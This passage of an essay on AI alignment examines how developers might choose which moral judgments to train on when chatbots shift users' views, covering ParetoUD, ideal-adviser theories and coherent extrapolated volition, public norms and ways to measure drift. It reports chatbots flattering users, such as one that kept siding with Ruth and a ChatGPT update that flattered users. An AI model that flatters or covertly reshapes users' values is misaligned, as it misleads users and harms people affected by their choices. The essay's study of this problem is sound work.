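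ParetoUD, the last criterion in the table, gives each self a veto instead of a weight. The AI may influence someone only if each of their possible selves, including those the AI could produce but never does, would score the result at least as high as if the AI had done nothing. Ruth's chatbot fails this test if her earlier self would rather have had no chatbot than one that talked her out of apologising. But Omar's chatbot may also fail if his earlier self would rather have had no help than a chatbot that made his schedule harder to write.

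Sometimes people welcome a change in advance. Pettigrew's example is Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to value frivolity a little more. Omar might similarly have wanted someone to tell him if he was treating people badly, without knowing what he would hear. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly represent such wishes about one's own future values.

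People can't always judge a change in advance, though. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that an experience such as becoming a parent can change what people care about in ways they can't fully imagine beforehand. An earlier self would then be vetoing a change it didn't understand. Much of what a chatbot can teach is easier to understand in advance than parenthood. Omar, for example, could have understood the point about childcare at any time, but nobody had mentioned it to him.

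### The same person without the AI

Ruth's and Omar's views would probably have changed somewhat anyway, through friends, books and age. A developer could therefore try to train on the judgments people would have reached without the AI. Unlike people's initial judgments, these include changes from other influences. A randomised trial can estimate them, at least on average, by including a group that doesn't use the chatbot.

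However, this makes life without AI the standard, and that life includes propaganda and bad company. Without AI, Omar might have kept giving his staff two days' notice for the rest of his career. It also doesn't help Derek, who would still have wanted to be a poet. Carroll and colleagues' stricter version forbids the AI to alter how people's views develop, which in most of their examples allows it only to do nothing. The estimate would also be rough, since people in the comparison group may take advice from friends who use chatbots.

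Comparing a chatbot's users with similar people who didn't use it is more useful for detecting the chatbot's influence than for judging whether that influence is good. If the users' moral judgments have shifted away from those of the non-users, the company has a reason to find out what changed their minds.

### What people would think after good reflection

Someone who reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water, doesn't really want what is in the glass. Ideal-adviser theories generalise from cases like this. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, by Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), traces the idea from Sidgwick in 1874 to Railton in 1986. Railton identified a person's good with what they would want themselves to want if they were fully informed and reasoned without error.

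This idea gives a reason to treat Ruth and Omar differently, which the scores do not. Ruth would probably want to apologise if she knew how much she had hurt her sister, whereas Omar would probably become surer of his new view if he learned more about his employees' lives.

Yudkowsky (2004) applied a similar idea to AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He proposed that a very powerful AI should act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. The AI should act only where people's idealised wishes agree strongly enough, and should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

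The philosopher David Sobel raised four objections to ideal-adviser theories, which Muehlhauser and Williamson apply to Yudkowsky's proposal:

- A person's ideal self at 30 may give different advice from their ideal self at 60.
- An adviser may have to live several lives to compare them, forgetting each before starting the next, and may be unable to judge them fairly once all the memories return.
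- The process might drive the adviser mad.
- An adviser used to a perfect existence might decide that the ordinary person would be better off dead.

Muehlhauser and Williamson reply that an AI could simulate several versions of the person who had developed differently, and let them vote and make trades. The versions could then disagree, and none would have to live more than one life. But it isn't clear that this answers the last objection, and somebody would still have to choose which versions vote. For Ruth, the result might depend on how many of them had reflected with a flattering chatbot.

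A comment on the same post, apparently by Yudkowsky, suggests limiting the influence of such versions by judging their desires by one's current values. He says that if he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin a great idea, but this is no reason to give it to him now. That seems right about heroin, but this approach again lets the present self decide, and Omar's earlier self might have dismissed what he later learned.

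People may also use claims about what someone "really" wants as an excuse to overrule them. Yudkowsky warned that people are too ready to interfere with others for their own good, and that friends should go no further than the person would readily agree to. He wrote that if someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* presents his proposal as a goal for an autonomous superintelligence, to be used only by developers who trust their ability to align it perfectly. Companies that train chatbots today can't calculate what Ruth would think after ideal reflection. At most, they can have the chatbot tell her relevant facts, ask her what her sister might say, and give her time to think again.

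### Norms for the job

Most people don't think doctors should prescribe whatever their patients rate most highly, and the norms of medicine don't change because one patient has come to like opioids. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), proposes a similar approach to AI, in which people would agree on norms for each of many systems instead of aligning one powerful system with everyone's combined preferences. A chatbot that advises on quarrels might have to consider the other person's side. Ruth's ratings could then affect its tone, but not whether it mentioned her sister.

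*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, the view that right and wrong depend on what people could agree to for their mutual benefit. Working out a full agreement for every decision would take too much time and thought, so the paper proposes that AI systems use approximations that take less of both, with different principles for different kinds of system.

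AI can also influence the people who agree on these norms. If most of them had spent years with flattering chatbots, they might decide that a good adviser should be loyal to the user. But a public norm is usually harder to change than one user's taste, because people have to state it openly and answer objections. Some of those objections can come from people such as Ruth's sister and Omar's staff, who never rate the chatbot's replies but live with the consequences. Ratings leave these people out whichever moment a developer chooses, which is a strong reason to prefer public norms where people can agree on them. On disputed questions, such as whether a chatbot can be wronged, there may be no norm to follow.

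### Judging the influence instead of the moment

Ruth and Omar also differ in how their views changed. Ruth's chatbot kept taking her side, while Omar's gave him a claim he could check with his staff.

Elster drew a related distinction between adaptive preferences and character planning, in which people deliberately adjust their wants to what is possible. Colburn argues that Elster never explained the difference properly. Colburn thinks the problem with adaptive preferences is covert influence, meaning that the person couldn't keep the preference if they knew what explained it. The fox could hardly go on thinking the grapes were sour if he realised that he thought so only because he couldn't reach them. In his view, an unconscious origin isn't enough to explain the problem, because hunger also has one and doesn't threaten anyone's autonomy.

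On this test, Ruth's new view looks doubtful. If she realised that the chatbot would have supported her whatever she had done, she would give its support much less weight. Omar could learn exactly how the chatbot had changed his mind and still agree with it. Kanwal and Tran propose broader conditions. They want people's values to stay coherent as they change and to rest on good information. They also want people to endorse those values on reflection, and they want limits on manipulation.

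A developer might turn these ideas into three requirements, that influence be open, give reasons and be reversible. None of them is enough alone:

- **Openness.** In the experiments with biased writing suggestions, people's attitudes shifted even when the researchers had warned them about the bias.
- **Reasons.** ChatGPT's advice on the trolley problem was about as persuasive without its argument, so a chatbot can give reasons that aren't what changes the user's mind.
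- **Reversibility.** Omar can't unlearn what he now knows about childcare, and it would be no improvement if he could. The requirement makes more sense if it means that he would reconsider after hearing a good argument, for instance that his staff prefer late schedules because they can swap shifts.

Judging the influence avoids having to say which Ruth is the real one, but it only partly avoids choosing a moment, because whoever decides what counts as a good reason will use their present standards, which AI may also have changed. If a new judgment fails the test, the developer still needs something else to train on, and the old judgment may fail too, for example if Ruth used to apologise only because her parents had punished her when she didn't.

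Even so, the test narrows the disagreement. People who can't agree on whether Ruth owes her sister an apology may still agree that the chatbot gave her no good reason to change her mind if it would have backed her regardless.

### What a developer could do now

A developer could begin with anchor questions, which are moral questions put to the same people at regular intervals. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version of Boerstler and colleagues' kidney experiment, with more than 400 people and three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to a repeated question about 6 to 20% of the time. Some came to consider fewer of the patients' characteristics, while others' answers seemed to vary at random.

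The direction of the changes helps separate drift from noise. Suppose 1,000 users answer a yes-or-no question twice and 100 change their answer. If the changes are random and the overall balance of opinion is stable, about 50 people should move each way. A split at least as uneven as 70 to 30 would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times. It would show that opinion had shifted overall, but a news story could have caused the shift as easily as the chatbot.

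Anchor questions have other limits. Of the 1,227 people who passed Keswani and colleagues' attention checks, only 132 completed all five sessions, and those who stay may not be typical. Kanwal and Tran also warn that asking people about their preferences can change those preferences.

To check whether a shift came from the chatbot, the developer could put the same questions to people who rarely use AI. Their answers wouldn't be a moral standard, since people who have never used a chatbot can also judge thoughtlessly. Recording how much each rater has used AI, and which systems, would allow finer comparisons, but it would mean collecting private information. Neither approach would account for the fact that people who choose to use AI may already judge differently from those who don't. A better method would be to randomly assign when volunteers start using a new chatbot, then compare those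 who have started with those who are still waiting.

Delayed ratings could help with enthusiasm that fades. A week after following the chatbot's advice, Ruth would know how her sister had reacted and might judge the advice differently. But a delay can't correct a lasting change in what Ruth wants from an adviser. A developer who relies on delayed ratings is also choosing people's later judgments over their earlier ones.

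A developer can also rely on written principles instead of ratings. Anthropic uses a constitution to train its Claude models, and in January 2026 it published a new version that mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways. Someone still has to interpret and enforce such principles, as OpenAI showed when it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users.

Principles may also influence the people who are supposed to judge them, as the moral theories behind Lyu and colleagues' chatbots influenced users. If millions of people discuss their quarrels with a chatbot that follows a company's principles, some of them may come to share those principles. A survey that later found broad public support would then partly measure the chatbot's influence. The company would learn more by asking people about the principles before training a chatbot on those principles.
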